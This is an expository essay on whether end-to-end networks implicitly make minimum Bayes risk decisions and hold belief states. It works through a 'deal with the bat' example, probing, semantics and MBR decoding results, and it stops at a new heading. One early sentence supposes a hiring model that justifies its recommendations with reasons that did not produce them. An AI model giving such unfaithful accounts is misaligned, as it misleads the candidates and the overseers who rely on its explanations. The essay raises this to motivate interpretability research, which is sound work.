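# Do end-to-end neural networks implicitly make minimum Bayes risk decisions, and do they represent beliefs and sentence meanings?

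## Minimum Bayes risk, belief states and end-to-end networks

In statistical decision theory, a minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decision is the action with the lowest expected loss, where the expectation weights each possible state of the world by its probability given the evidence. Calculating this by hand requires a list of probabilities and a table of losses, but many neural networks have neither as a separate part. Engineers train these end-to-end networks by using an optimisation procedure to adjust the weights until the final outputs score better, without specifying what the intermediate stages should compute.

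According to one argument, a network that acts well on every input must produce something close to the MBR decision each time. That decision depends on the probabilities of different states of the world, so the network's earlier layers must supply something like a belief about the world or, where the input is a sentence, about what the sentence means. If the argument held, researchers might be able to find a network's beliefs by looking inside it. This would be useful because, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a language model that interviews job candidates might justify its recommendations with reasons that played no part in producing them.

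### The decision rule

Write w for a state of the world, x for the input and a for an action. The loss L(a, w) is a number that measures how bad action a is when the world is in state w. The posterior p(w|x) is the probability of state w once the input x is known, as opposed to the prior p(w), its probability beforehand. The MBR decision is then

a*(x) = argmin over a of Σ_w p(w|x) L(a, w)

where "argmin over a" means the action that makes the sum smallest. For each available action, multiply its loss in each state by the probability of that state, add up the products, and take the action with the lowest total.

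Suppose a household assistant receives the message "Deal with the bat". The speaker may mean an animal, with probability p, or a baseball bat, with probability 1 − p. If one in five household messages about bats concerns an animal, and people write "deal with" in 60% of the messages about animals and 35% of those about baseball bats, then Bayes' rule gives p = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.35) = 0.3. The assistant has three options, and the worst mistake would be to store a live animal with the sports equipment.

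| Action | Loss if an animal | Loss if a baseball bat | Expected loss | At p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store it with the sports kit | 10 | 0 | 10p | 3 |
| Call wildlife control | 0 | 4 | 4(1 − p) | 2.8 |
| Ask which bat the speaker means | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Asking has clearly the lowest expected loss. Its loss of 1 is lower than that of storing (10p) when p is above 0.1, and lower than that of wildlife control (4(1 − p)) when p is below 0.75. The MBR action is therefore to ask whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.75.

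Without the option of asking, the two remaining actions have equal expected losses when 10p = 4(1 − p), at p of about 0.29. So at p = 0.3, calling wildlife control is slightly better than storing, even though the speaker more probably means a baseball bat. MBR decisions depend on the losses as well as the probabilities. They coincide with acting on the most probable state only for special losses, such as when each state has one right action and every mistake has the same loss.

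The abbreviation MBR is most familiar from machine translation. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) explain in *It's MBR All the Way Down* that "MBR decoding" is an explicit procedure, run outside the network, that picks the candidate output with the lowest expected loss under the network's own distribution. This procedure applies the same formula, but it is not evidence about what the network computes internally.

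### Pipelines and end-to-end networks

An engineer could build the bat calculation into the assistant explicitly, as a pipeline. One component lists the sentence's candidate meanings with their probabilities, another holds the loss table, and the last computes the three sums and picks the smallest.

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook that works very nearly this way. A text classifier reads an email and outputs the probability that the user will want to see the calendar or make an appointment. Its initial training set held about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on that probability and on the expected harms and benefits, LookOut does nothing, asks the user, or tries to fill in the appointment. Horvitz plots the expected utility of acting and of not acting (utility is loss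 with the sign reversed) as straight lines against the probability. Acting is better above the threshold where the lines cross. The 0.29 in the bat example is a threshold of this kind.

A pipeline has to keep its uncertainty until the end. A parser that passed on only the likelier meaning would output "baseball bat", and the assistant would store it at an expected loss of 3, when asking would have a loss of only 1. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, make the same point about a robot navigating an office building with unreliable sensors. Acting as if it were at the most probable location is sometimes good enough, but a lost robot may do better to read a map or ask for directions, depending on how uncertain it is.

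They therefore split the agent into a state estimator, which updates the probabilities after every action and observation, and a policy, which maps those probabilities to the next action. They model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent's actions change a state it can only partly observe.

Some spoken dialogue systems use the same design. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reviews systems that keep an explicit Bayesian model of uncertainty, because speech recognisers make errors in noisy environments, and that optimise the policy by reward. Exact computation in these systems is intractable. Kaelbling and colleagues also consider it a weakness of their own methods that someone must list the states of the world one by one. A list of the possible meanings of English sentences would be very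 long.

An end-to-end network avoids the list because it is a single function from x to a. In a workshop talk on dialogue systems, Williams (2010) compared two designs. One maps the whole history of a conversation directly to the next action. The other uses a tracker to condense the history into a dialogue state, then maps that state to an action. Williams said that separating the two steps is often more convenient, since the number of possible histories multiplies with every turn.

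Agents built on large language models have largely gone back to the single function from history to action. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) describe these agents as writing out the history as text, feeding it to the model and parsing an action from the reply. They object that the model may act differently on two histories that justify exactly the same posterior but differ in order or formatting. They propose returning to the pipeline, with an external module that computes the posterior by Bayes' rule and passes it to the language model in place of the history. Sensitivity to wording is a fair criticism of the model's behaviour, but it leaves open whether the model's activations contain a belief, since they could encode one along with the irrelevant details of the text.

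### Belief states and sentence meanings

Kaelbling and colleagues use "belief state" for the probability distribution itself and show how it changes as a robot moves along a corridor of four squares. The robot recognises the third square, the goal, when it arrives there, but the other three look alike. When the robot tries to move east or west, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves the opposite way. If it has no room to move, it stays where it is. The robot is equally likely to start in any square except the goal, so its initial belief state is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333).

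The robot moves east and does not see the goal. If it had started in the second square, it would very probably have reached the goal, so that possibility loses most of its weight, and the belief state becomes (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). A second move east, again without seeing the goal, gives (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The robot can now discard its record of both moves. The distribution is a sufficient statistic for the history, so no further detail about the past would improve the estimate of where the robot is or raise its expected reward.

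An end-to-end network has no designated place for each probability, so the term "belief state" needs a wider sense for networks. Here it means an internal quantity from which one can recover the posterior, however it is encoded. *Temporal Difference Variational Auto-Encoder* (2018) similarly defines a "neural belief state" as a code that a network extracts from the observations so far, such that the probabilities of the hidden state given the code approximate its probabilities given the observations. *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (2018) also accepts a vector that encodes the distribution in place of the distribution itself.

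This condition is weak because the posterior is a function of the input, so even a network that copied its input unchanged through every layer would technically contain a belief state. Finding a belief state is informative only if the posterior can be recovered in a simple way, or if the network has discarded much of the other information in the input.

In *Working notes on language and the representation of meaning*, Andreas informally proposes that an utterance's meaning for a given person is the update it makes to that person's belief state. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, apply a related criterion to the messages that artificial agents learn to send each other. Under this criterion, a message and a phrase of ordinary language mean the same thing if they induce the same belief about the world.

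On this view, the shift to probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 is much, but not all, of what "Deal with the bat" means to the assistant. The sentence is also an instruction, and Andreas treats instructions as changes to the value a hearer places on courses of action. In the bat example, those values are written into the loss table in advance, so the instruction doesn't change them. A linguist who takes a meaning to be a logical formula, the same for every hearer, would want more than a belief state in any case.

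### Layers, cuts and two kinds of sufficiency

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next, and these intermediate numbers are called activations. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, called its embedding. Herrmann and Levinstein then describe two steps in each layer. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network transforms each token's embedding separately. For the prompt "New Orleans is in", the prediction of the next word depends only on the last layer's embedding of "in", so everything relevant about "New" and "Orleans" must have reached that embedding by then.

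We can split the network after some layer into a prefix h, the layers before the cut, and a suffix g, the layers after it, so that the network's output is g(h(x)). The suffix receives only the activations h(x), so two inputs with identical h(x) must get the same output. In a transformer, h(x) must include every token's embedding at that layer, because later attention steps may use them.

A representation h(x) is decision-sufficient for a particular loss if some function of h(x) gives the MBR action for every x. It is posterior-sufficient if some function of h(x) gives the whole posterior p(w|x) for every x, and in that case h(x) is a belief state. Posterior-sufficiency implies decision-sufficiency for any loss over the same states, because the MBR formula depends on x only through p(w|x).

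The reverse does not hold. For the bat, the decision depends only on which of three ranges contains p: under 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.75, or over 0.75. A prefix can therefore map a message with p = 0.2 and a message with p = 0.6 to identical activations without increasing the expected loss under this loss table, though a different loss for asking could make the distinction matter.

There are also intermediate cases. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026), a paper on decisions that extend over time, distinguishes a representation that retains the full posterior over everything unknown from one that retains only the posterior of some function of it. For example, an assistant might track the exact probability that "bat" means the animal rather than the baseball bat, but retain no information about the animal's species or who owns the baseball bat.

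### Three claims about a network

The statement that a network "makes Bayesian decisions" covers three claims. The first, about behaviour, is that the output equals the MBR action or comes close to it for every input. An experimenter who knows the posterior and the loss can test this without looking inside the network, by checking whether the assistant stores, asks and calls in the right ranges of p. The second is that a belief is decodable, meaning that one can recover p from the activations h(x). The third and strongest is that the network uses the belief. This means that the suffix computes its choice from the quantity that encodes p, and that changing this quantity while everything else stayed fixed would change the action as the loss table specifies.

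A probe is a small, separate model trained to predict some quantity, such as p, from a network's activations without the original input. If it succeeds, the activations encode the quantity in a form that the probe can extract, but *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several limitations of the method.

In an intervention, the experimenter edits the activations, for instance so that they encode p = 0.05 instead of p = 0.3, and checks whether the output changes from asking to storing. This directly tests whether the network uses the encoded probability. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers have this kind of access to language models but not to human minds.

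Some of the three claims can be true when others are false. A network that kept only the three labels would act perfectly, but p could not be decoded from its activations. If the network computed its answer from the wording of the message by a separate route, a probe might recover p from activations that the suffix does not use. A network could also compute its choice from an encoded p but choose badly because it was trained on the wrong losses.

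Kalburge (2025) examined networks optimised for a task and found that they did not generalise out of sample, compress their inputs or develop easily decodable representations. This is evidence that decodable beliefs need not appear. Kalburge leaves open the conditions under which truly probabilistic representations emerge.

Herrmann and Levinstein list use, accuracy, coherence and uniformity as the four requirements on a belief-like representation, and a representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. They also object to inferring a system's mechanism from its goal. Sceptics argue that a language model merely predicts sequences and therefore cannot know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans came to track the truth in some domains. The objection applies equally to the opposite inference, that a network computes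 probabilities because its training goal rewards good decisions.

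## The argument that a network's later layers act on a belief state

The argument that a trained network must contain something like a belief has four steps:

1. Under uncertainty, the right action is the MBR decision.
2. The network picks good actions for every input, so its output approximates a*(x).
3. Cut the network after any layer. The suffix turns the activations h(x) into that same action.
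4. The suffix therefore approximates a decision procedure, and h(x) plays the part of the belief state on which that procedure acts.

This four-step version of the argument is a reconstruction that combines parts of separate work on decision theory, machine learning and language. The most similar explicit argument is about networks that predict rather than act.

### The four steps applied to the bat

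Step 1 is standard decision theory. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) applies it to an actor who has to make a movement after an uncertain observation. The movement can differ from the one the actor intended, so the expectation also has to cover possible slips. Suppose the speaker fails to hear the household assistant's question one time in ten, and the assistant then stores the bat by default. At p = 0.3, the expected loss of trying to ask rises from 1 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, which is still the lowest of the three. The actor forms a posterior before choosing, and the argument applies the same order to a network's layers.

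Step 2 is about behaviour. Suppose three messages give probabilities of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.9 that the speaker means an animal. The best actions are, in order, to store the bat, to ask, and to call wildlife control, and a good network outputs exactly those. *End-to-End Learning for Stochastic Optimization* (2023) proves that if training finds the lowest possible average loss, and the family of functions available to the network is flexible enough, then the trained network's output coincides with the MBR action. "Flexible enough" means roughly that if one changed the network's outputs on any set of inputs and left the rest alone, some setting of the weights would produce the resulting function. No network of fixed size meets that condition exactly, and training may stop short of the lowest loss, so step 2 uses the word "approximates".

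The posterior in the theorem is the one that the training data imply, so the paper stresses choosing a training set that reflects one's prior beliefs. In the bat example, one in five messages about bats concerned an animal. If only one in twenty did in the training data, the same words would give p = (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.35), or about 0.08, and the best action would be to store the bat. A network that learned this would act well on messages like those in its training data, but badly in a house with a bat roost in the loft, where more of the messages would be about animals.

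Step 3 needs no evidence, because a network is a chain of functions and we can always group the later ones into a single function. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) writes every predictor as a representation followed by a "head". It proves that some head can produce MBR actions from a representation exactly when at least one MBR rule is a function of that representation alone. In a network that always chooses the MBR action, the suffix is such a head at every cut, so the activations at every layer are decision-sufficient for that loss. This constrains the prefix, because if it produced identical activations for the messages with p = 0.05 and p = 0.3, no suffix could store the bat in one case and ask in the other.

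Step 4 compares the suffix with the last component of a pipeline. That component receives 0.3 and calculates that asking has the lowest expected loss. The suffix receives h(x), without the words of the message, and selects the same option. Its choice also matches the pipeline's on every other message. So h(x) seems to serve the same function as the 0.3. If that is right, engineers can get a belief state by training on actions alone, without listing the states of the world.

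### What the argument would mean for sentence meaning

Much of formal semantics represents the meaning of a sentence as a logical form, a formula that is true in some situations and false in others. A semantic parser is a program that translates sentences into such formulas or into database queries. If step 4 is right, a network that learns to act on sentences may not need the formula. Its early layers would extract from "Deal with the bat" a change in the probability of an animal, from 0.2 to 0.3, and the sentence's meaning would mostly be that change.

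Andreas develops this view of meaning in the working notes, which don't mention neural networks or MBR decisions. The notes model the world as a POMDP, like the one for the robot in the corridor, in which other people's utterances are observations and one's own are actions. Apart from performatives (utterances such as "I promise", which bring about what they describe), speech directly affects only people's beliefs, and their behaviour changes as a result.

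Each state in this model includes its own history, so a belief covers whole sequences of events, past and future. "I am eating truffles" concentrates probability on the states in which the speaker is eating them now. "I will eat truffles tomorrow" raises the probability of futures that contain the event, and a sentence with "might" raises it by less. "You must buy truffles tomorrow" changes the hearer's estimate of the value of those futures. Andreas divides a sentence's meaning into three parts: the type of update, a predicate that picks out the relevant sequences of events, and the size and direction of the change.

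The predicate looks a lot like a logical formula. Andreas objects to stopping there, because a formula doesn't yet explain how anyone will interpret the utterance. In a story from the notes, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thanks her host as she leaves a dinner party, but says an obscenity instead of the word "thank". The host tells her she's very welcome. Interpreted word by word, her sentence would be an insult, but she had correctly predicted how the host would interpret it.

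On this account, the meaning also varies with the hearer. In the bat example, the words "deal with" multiply the odds that the bat is an animal by 0.6/0.35, or about 1.7. That raises the household assistant's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, but it would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.63 for an assistant at a bat sanctuary. Defining the meaning as the multiplier instead of the change in belief would give both assistants the same meaning, but only if they had the same expectations about how people talk about bats.

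A belief update and a formula can also coexist. In Goodman and Lassiter's model (*Probabilistic Semantics and Pragmatics*, 2014), the words of a sentence combine into an expression in a "language of thought" that is true or false in each world the hearer can imagine. A hearer who takes the sentence literally drops the worlds where it is false and rescales the probabilities of the others. A hearer who interprets it more fully also reasons about why the speaker chose those words.

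Dynamic semantics, an older formal tradition, likewise treats each sentence as an update to a running record of the people and things under discussion. Andreas (2021) connects this tradition to language models in a set of slides. In one example, Janet and Penny go to the store to get Jack a top, but it turns out that Jack already has one. The record contains the people, the top and the fact that Jack has it, which affects how likely he is to get another. Finding such a record in a network's activations would be evidence of both a belief and some logical structure.

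*Learning from Language* (Andreas, 2018) considers the more radical possibility of a useful semantics without logical forms, in which a model would learn to map utterances directly to probability distributions over states of the world. According to the four-step argument, the prefix of a network should come to compute a similar mapping without anyone training it to.

In the opening invited talk at a 2014 workshop on semantic parsing, Mooney said that you can't cram the meaning of a whole sentence into a single vector. The worry is easy to understand if the meaning is a formula, because formulas can be arbitrarily long and can nest inside one another, while a vector has a fixed number of entries with limited precision. Eventually, the vectors for different formulas become too similar to tell apart.

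A vector that encodes a distribution over situations is a different proposal, because it doesn't have to preserve the sentence's structure. "The bat is asleep and the window is open" and "The window is open and the bat is asleep" have different formulas, but they should leave a literal-minded hearer with the same probabilities, so one vector could serve for both.

But distributions can also be too large to write out in full. Goodman and Lassiter point out that a full table of probabilities for n yes-or-no facts needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. For 20 facts about a household, that is more than a million, too many for a vector with a few thousand entries to list. The vector would have to exploit regularities, such as facts that have no bearing on each other, or leave out whatever doesn't affect the choice of action. For the bat, the single number p is enough. Mooney's remark also applies less directly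 to today's networks, because a transformer's activations at any cut include a vector for every token.

### From what is computed to how

The argument depends mostly on the move from step 3 to step 4. Step 1 sets a standard for good action. An experimenter who knows the posterior and the losses can check step 2 by watching what the network does, and step 3 is true of any network that passes the check. But step 4 adds a claim about how the suffix works.

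The phrase "approximates a decision procedure" is ambiguous. It may mean only that the suffix produces the outputs that a decision procedure would produce. That follows from the earlier steps, but "belief state" is then just a name for whatever the suffix receives. On a stronger reading, the suffix computes its decision from probabilities encoded in h(x). The earlier steps don't establish this, because a prefix that passed on only the label "ask" would give the suffix no probabilities to use.

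Sevetlidis points out that a predictor's behaviour need not determine what its representation contains. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) reports a practical example, in which recurrent networks gave Bayes-optimal answers without compressing their inputs optimally.

Goodman and Lassiter say that their theory describes what a mind computes, so they need not worry about which algorithm the mind uses. In one of their examples, a game of tug-of-war, men and women may differ in average strength, but the reasoner doesn't know in advance which sex is stronger. After learning that Jane is stronger than Bob and Jim, and that Pat is strong too, the reasoner assigns a probability of 0.63 to Pat being female. One way to get this number is to simulate the players many times, discard the simulations that don't fit the observations, and count how often Pat is female in the rest. Other algorithms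 approximate the same distribution more efficiently, and someone who saw only the answer of 0.63 couldn't tell which algorithm produced it.

In the 2018 thesis, Andreas models the receiver of a message as performing one step of Bayesian inference. Andreas similarly allows that neither humans nor the trained agents in the study generally compute an explicit representation of the posterior, though past work has found that both "can be modeled as Bayesian reasoners".

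Some engineers rely on a form of step 4 as a working assumption. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies agents that must infer facts about the world from their teammates' actions. During training the agents have access to one another's policies, so in principle they could calculate an explicit Bayesian belief. But if each agent acted on such a belief, its teammates would need beliefs about that belief, and so on, which would take too much computation. The paper instead uses recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence one item at a time and update a state vector. This vector is expected to come to hold an implicit summary of the relevant probabilities, though probably not exact beliefs.

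Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a language model that predicts the next word can infer and represent properties of the person who wrote the text. This claim doesn't depend on the model choosing actions with low expected loss.

The argument most similar to the four-step argument is in Gordon and Philipose's 2018 slide deck, *Free Inference and Instant Training*. They state that "any RNN has to do approximate Bayesian inference" to achieve low loss. They reason that the state at each moment implicitly represents the probability of the future given the history, because the network can be run forward to sample possible futures. They conclude that the rule that updates the state must approximate conditioning on each new observation.

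This reasoning also infers how the update rule works from what it computes, but matching the results of conditioning doesn't establish how the rule obtains them. Gordon and Philipose want to make the implicit representation explicit by training the state to predict further statistics, such as the mean and covariance of the next few observations.

Even so, their conclusion is better supported than step 4 because of what the network outputs. A network that predicts well after every possible history has to give the right probability to each next observation, and we can run it forward to recover the probabilities of whole futures from its state. For those futures, the state is a belief state in the wide sense. The household assistant outputs only "store", "ask" or "call", and correct choices among those three don't guarantee that anyone could recover p from its activations.

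## What the training loss asks a network to output

Step 2 of the argument, that a well-trained network outputs roughly the MBR decision, holds in an idealised case, but only for the training loss. People often judge the output by a different loss. For example, a translation network is usually trained to predict the next word, while its users care about the quality of whole sentences.

### From average loss to a decision for each input

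Training adjusts a network f to lower its average loss over many pairs of an input x and a state w. With unlimited data, that average approaches

R(f) = Σ_x p(x) Σ_w p(w|x) L(f(x), w)

where p(x) is how often input x occurs. The inner sum is the expected loss of the action f(x) given x, exactly as in the MBR formula. With unlimited capacity, the network can choose each f(x) separately, so lowering one inner sum lowers the total and leaves the rest alone. The total is lowest when every inner sum is lowest, which means that f(x) is the MBR action a*(x) for every x that occurs.

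The network does not need to be given the posterior. Suppose "Deal with the bat" occurs 1,000 times in the training data, and the speaker means an animal in 300 of those cases. The total loss is 300 × 10 = 3,000 for always storing the bat, 700 × 4 = 2,800 for always calling wildlife control, and 1,000 for always asking. Training that lowers the total loss will favour asking, even though none of the examples contains the probability 0.3.

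A network with limited capacity may have to take a worse action on some inputs to reduce its total loss. For example, a small network might be unable to distinguish two messages, one with p = 0.05 that occurs 900 times and one with p = 0.3 that occurs 100 times. Storing the bat in response to both gives a total loss of 900 × 0.5 + 100 × 3 = 750, while asking in response to both gives 1,000. The network will learn to store, which is the wrong action for the rarer message. An input that never occurs in training has p(x) = 0, so it adds nothing to the total loss, and the derivation doesn't constrain the network's action on it.

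### Different losses, different decisions

The derivation works for any loss, so the choice of loss determines what the ideal network outputs. Under 0–1 loss, a wrong answer has loss 1 and the right answer has loss 0. The expected loss of answering a is 1 − p(a|x), so the best answer is the most probable state, the mode.

Squared error applies when the state w is a number and the network outputs a guess a. Given the input x, the expected value of (a − w)² equals the variance of w plus (a − m)², where m is the mean of w. The network can't affect the variance, so its best guess is m. For a yes-or-no question coded as 1 or 0, the mean is the probability of "yes", so the best guess gives the complete posterior. For other quantities, the mean leaves out much of the posterior. If a loft contains either no bats or 100, with equal probability, the best guess is 50, the same as for a loft that certainly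 contains 50.

Under log loss, the network outputs a probability q(w) for each state w, and its loss is −log q(w) for the state that turns out to be true. The expected loss, −Σ_w p(w|x) log q(w), is lowest when q equals the posterior p(w|x). For the bat at p = 0.3, the expected loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.61 for an output of 0.3, 0.69 for 0.5, and 0.76 for 0.1.

| Training loss | Ideal output | For the bat at p = 0.3 (animal = 1, baseball bat = 0) |
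|---|---|---|
| 0–1 loss | The mode | 0, "baseball bat" |
| Squared error | The mean | 0.3 |
| Log loss | The whole posterior | 0.3 for an animal, 0.7 for a baseball bat |
| The assistant's loss table | The action with the lowest expected loss | Ask |

Each row is an MBR decision for its own loss. With log loss, the "action" is reporting probabilities, and the choice between storing, calling and asking still has to be made.

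### Text generators and the most probable sentence

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives the probability of the sentence. Engineers normally train the model on log loss first. In the ideal case, a translation network's probabilities would match how often human translators choose each translation, but they wouldn't identify the best one.

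*What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) calls this task distribution estimation and distinguishes it from response prediction, where a system tries to give one answer that is right. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a network should give heads a probability of 0.6 when estimating the distribution, but a probability of 1 when predicting the next toss. This is because always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads at random on 60% of tosses is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

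Engineers add a decoding rule to get one translation out of a distribution. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding picks the most probable sentence. An exact search for that sentence is usually too slow, so most systems approximate it with beam search, which extends a few of the most probable partial sentences one token at a time.

The most probable sentence can be a poor choice even when all the probabilities are correct. Suppose a network translates "Deal with the bat" into French after a conversation that makes the animal meaning more likely. One candidate translation is about a baseball bat ("batte"), and two near-synonymous candidates are about the animal ("chauve-souris"). A utility function gives a candidate 1 if it is identical to the correct translation, 0.9 if it is a near-synonym, and 0 if it is about the wrong kind of bat.

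| Candidate | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Occupe-toi de la batte | 0.40 | 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 |
| Occupe-toi de la chauve-souris | 0.35 | 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.575 |
| Charge-toi de la chauve-souris | 0.25 | 0.25 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.565 |

MAP decoding picks the baseball bat, although the network gives the animal a total probability of 0.60, because two sentences about the animal split that probability and MAP decoding ignores their similarity. MAP decoding is itself a form of MBR decoding, as Eikema and Aziz (2020) point out in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*. Its utility is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, though few people would judge a translation that way.

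Real systems can't list every sentence, so MBR decoding samples translations from the network, treats each in turn as if it were correct, and picks the candidate with the highest average utility. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* recommends the principle for imperfect models because it uses the whole distribution instead of relying on any single sample being good. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the result approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of sampled references, so halving the gap takes about four times as many samples.

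### Experiments with MBR decoding

Eikema and Aziz trained networks to translate between English and German on about 5.9 million sentence pairs, and between English and both Nepali and Sinhala on far fewer. They drew 1,000 random translations of each test sentence from the network. On average, the distinct translations together accounted for 6.9% to 9.1% of the total probability for English and German, and under 1% for the other two language pairs. For 87% of the Nepali sentences translated into English, all 1,000 translations were different.

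When probability is spread this thinly, the most probable sentence represents very little of what the network has learned. On held-out training data, the random samples resembled human translations fairly well in length, vocabulary and word order, while beam search outputs were usually too short. This supports the idea that training on log loss yields a distribution similar to the data's.

Eikema and Aziz then tried MBR decoding with only 30 samples. They used METEOR, an automatic score that compares a translation with a human one, as the utility. On the test sets, MBR decoding scored 26.0 on average for Nepali and Sinhala, against 24.3 for beam search, but only 34.4 for English and German, against 37.1. They also used METEOR to evaluate the translations, which favours MBR decoding because it optimises that score.

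Two years later, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues avoided that problem in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* by having professional translators mark the errors. They used networks that translated news between English and German, and sampled 1,000 translations per sentence. They tried several utilities, including BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. The error score counts 5 for a major error and 1 for most minor ones, so lower is better.

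| English to German | Professional error score | BLEU (word overlap with a human translation) | Log-probability under the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.030 | 34.3 | −11.5 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.1 | 1.571 | 29.2 | −18.7 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.2 | 1.661 | 25.4 | −24.4 |
| Human translation | 0.388 | 31.5 | −38.0 |

From English to German, decoding with either version of BLEURT gave significantly better translations than beam search, and the network assigned those translations much lower probability. From German to English, the error score also fell, from 0.345 to 0.272 with version 0.2, but the paper does not claim that this improvement is significant.

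The utility mattered a great deal. With YiSi, a score based on overlap between word embeddings, MBR decoding from English to German made more errors than beam search (2.445). The quality of the distribution mattered too. When Freitag and colleagues repeated the BLEURT experiment with a network about a quarter of the size, professionals rated MBR decoding at 3.55 and beam search at 4.31 on a scale from 0 to 6.

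Jinnai (2025; journal version May 2026) compared the two methods on speech in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*. With the largest version of Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, MBR decoding cut the word error rate on clean audiobook recordings from 3.6% to 2.9% using 64 samples, and to 3.1% using only four. The utility was BLEU rather than word error rate. MBR decoding also improved speech translation between Japanese and English in both directions.

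The exception was a set of recorded meetings with added noise, where the error rate rose from 38.0% to 56.8%. The increase came mainly from utterances of fewer than six words. If one sample is "yeah" and another is "yes", BLEU finds no overlap, so the expected utilities give little basis for choosing between them. Jinnai also tried a different type of recogniser. Its probabilities were so concentrated that every random sample matched its ordinary output, so MBR decoding had no alternatives to choose from.

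In *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) split the MBR rule into four factors and varied the weight of each in 12 translation settings, then repeated the analysis on summarisation and image captioning. The results depended much more on the choice of utility than on the task. For example, giving more weight to how well a candidate predicts the sampled references generally lowered BLEU but raised BERTScore, a measure based on embeddings. In the example they give of choosing better weights, the score on a measure of character overlap rose only from 50.05 to 50.18.

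### What the gains from MBR decoding mean for step 2

Freitag and colleagues used an outside procedure to find translations with higher expected BLEURT scores than the systems' ordinary outputs under the same distribution, and professionals preferred them. This means the ordinary outputs weren't the MBR decisions for BLEURT. So step 2 is false of these systems if a good action means a translation that BLEURT or a professional would rate highly.

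This is consistent with the derivation from average loss. The engineers trained the networks on log loss, for which the ideal output is a distribution, and added beam search afterwards as a separate program. Part of the improvement also came from information from human ratings that BLEURT added, since the networks had never trained on such ratings.

The gains suggest that the distributions contain useful information that beam search doesn't use. Averaging over samples helps only if the samples cluster around good translations, which would explain why it failed with the smaller network. Jinnai notes that if a model's outputs are systematically too short, MBR decoding will pick one from the middle of the short ones.

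### Training on the decision itself

Engineers can also change the training so that the network's ordinary output becomes the decision they want. One method is minimum risk training, which Shen and colleagues applied to neural machine translation. For a source sentence x with human translation r, the training loss is

Σ_y q(y|x) [1 − u(y, r)]

where q(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to translation y, and u is the utility. This is the average loss of the network's own translations, weighted by how likely it is to produce them. In practice, a sample stands in for the full sum, and training shifts probability towards the sampled translations that score better than average.

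In the French example, the three translations have expected losses of 0.60, 0.425 and 0.435, averaged over which translation is correct. The training loss is the average of these numbers weighted by the network's probabilities, so it is lowest when the network puts all its probability on "Occupe-toi de la chauve-souris". The ideal output probabilities are therefore 0, 1 and 0, whereas log loss would produce 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The network now makes the MBR decision for the chosen utility, but nobody can recover the posterior from its output.

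Fine-tuning on MBR outputs has a similar effect. Engineers run MBR decoding on many source sentences, then continue training the network on log loss with the chosen translations as the correct answers. Log loss still makes the network match its training data, but the data now contain one selected answer per input. After ideal training, the network gives that answer a probability of 1, and ordinary decoding produces it without any sampling. More generally, Wagner and Abend point out that a model trained on log loss will concentrate its probability like this if its training text consists of predictions. For example, someone who sensibly predicts tosses of the 60% coin will write "heads" every time, so a model trained on those predictions will learn to give "heads" all the probability.

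Reinforcement learning doesn't need a correct answer for each input. The network produces an output, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted so that highly rewarded outputs become more probable. For chatbots, the reward usually comes from another model trained on human feedback. If a reward is a loss with the sign reversed, maximising the average reward gives the MBR decision by the same derivation as before. As Wagner and Abend explain, the simplest version of this training would put all the probability on the response with the highest reward. In practice, developers penalise the model for moving too far from the distribution it had after earlier training.

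The penalty produces a compromise. If p₀ is the earlier distribution, r(y) is the reward for output y, and β sets the strength of a standard penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p₀), the best distribution is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where "∝" means that the right-hand side is rescaled to add up to 1. Take the expected utilities in the French example as rewards and set β to 0.1. The probabilities change from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to about 0.11, 0.54 and 0.35. These numbers are neither the frequencies with which translators choose each sentence nor a clean decision. Someone who knew p₀ and β could work back to the rewards, but the probability of 0.54 alone no longer says how likely that translation is to be correct.

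Training a network on the decision makes step 2 true for the loss that people care about, but it replaces or distorts the probabilities that log loss would have produced. This makes it harder to find beliefs in the network's output.

### Good decisions with badly calibrated probabilities

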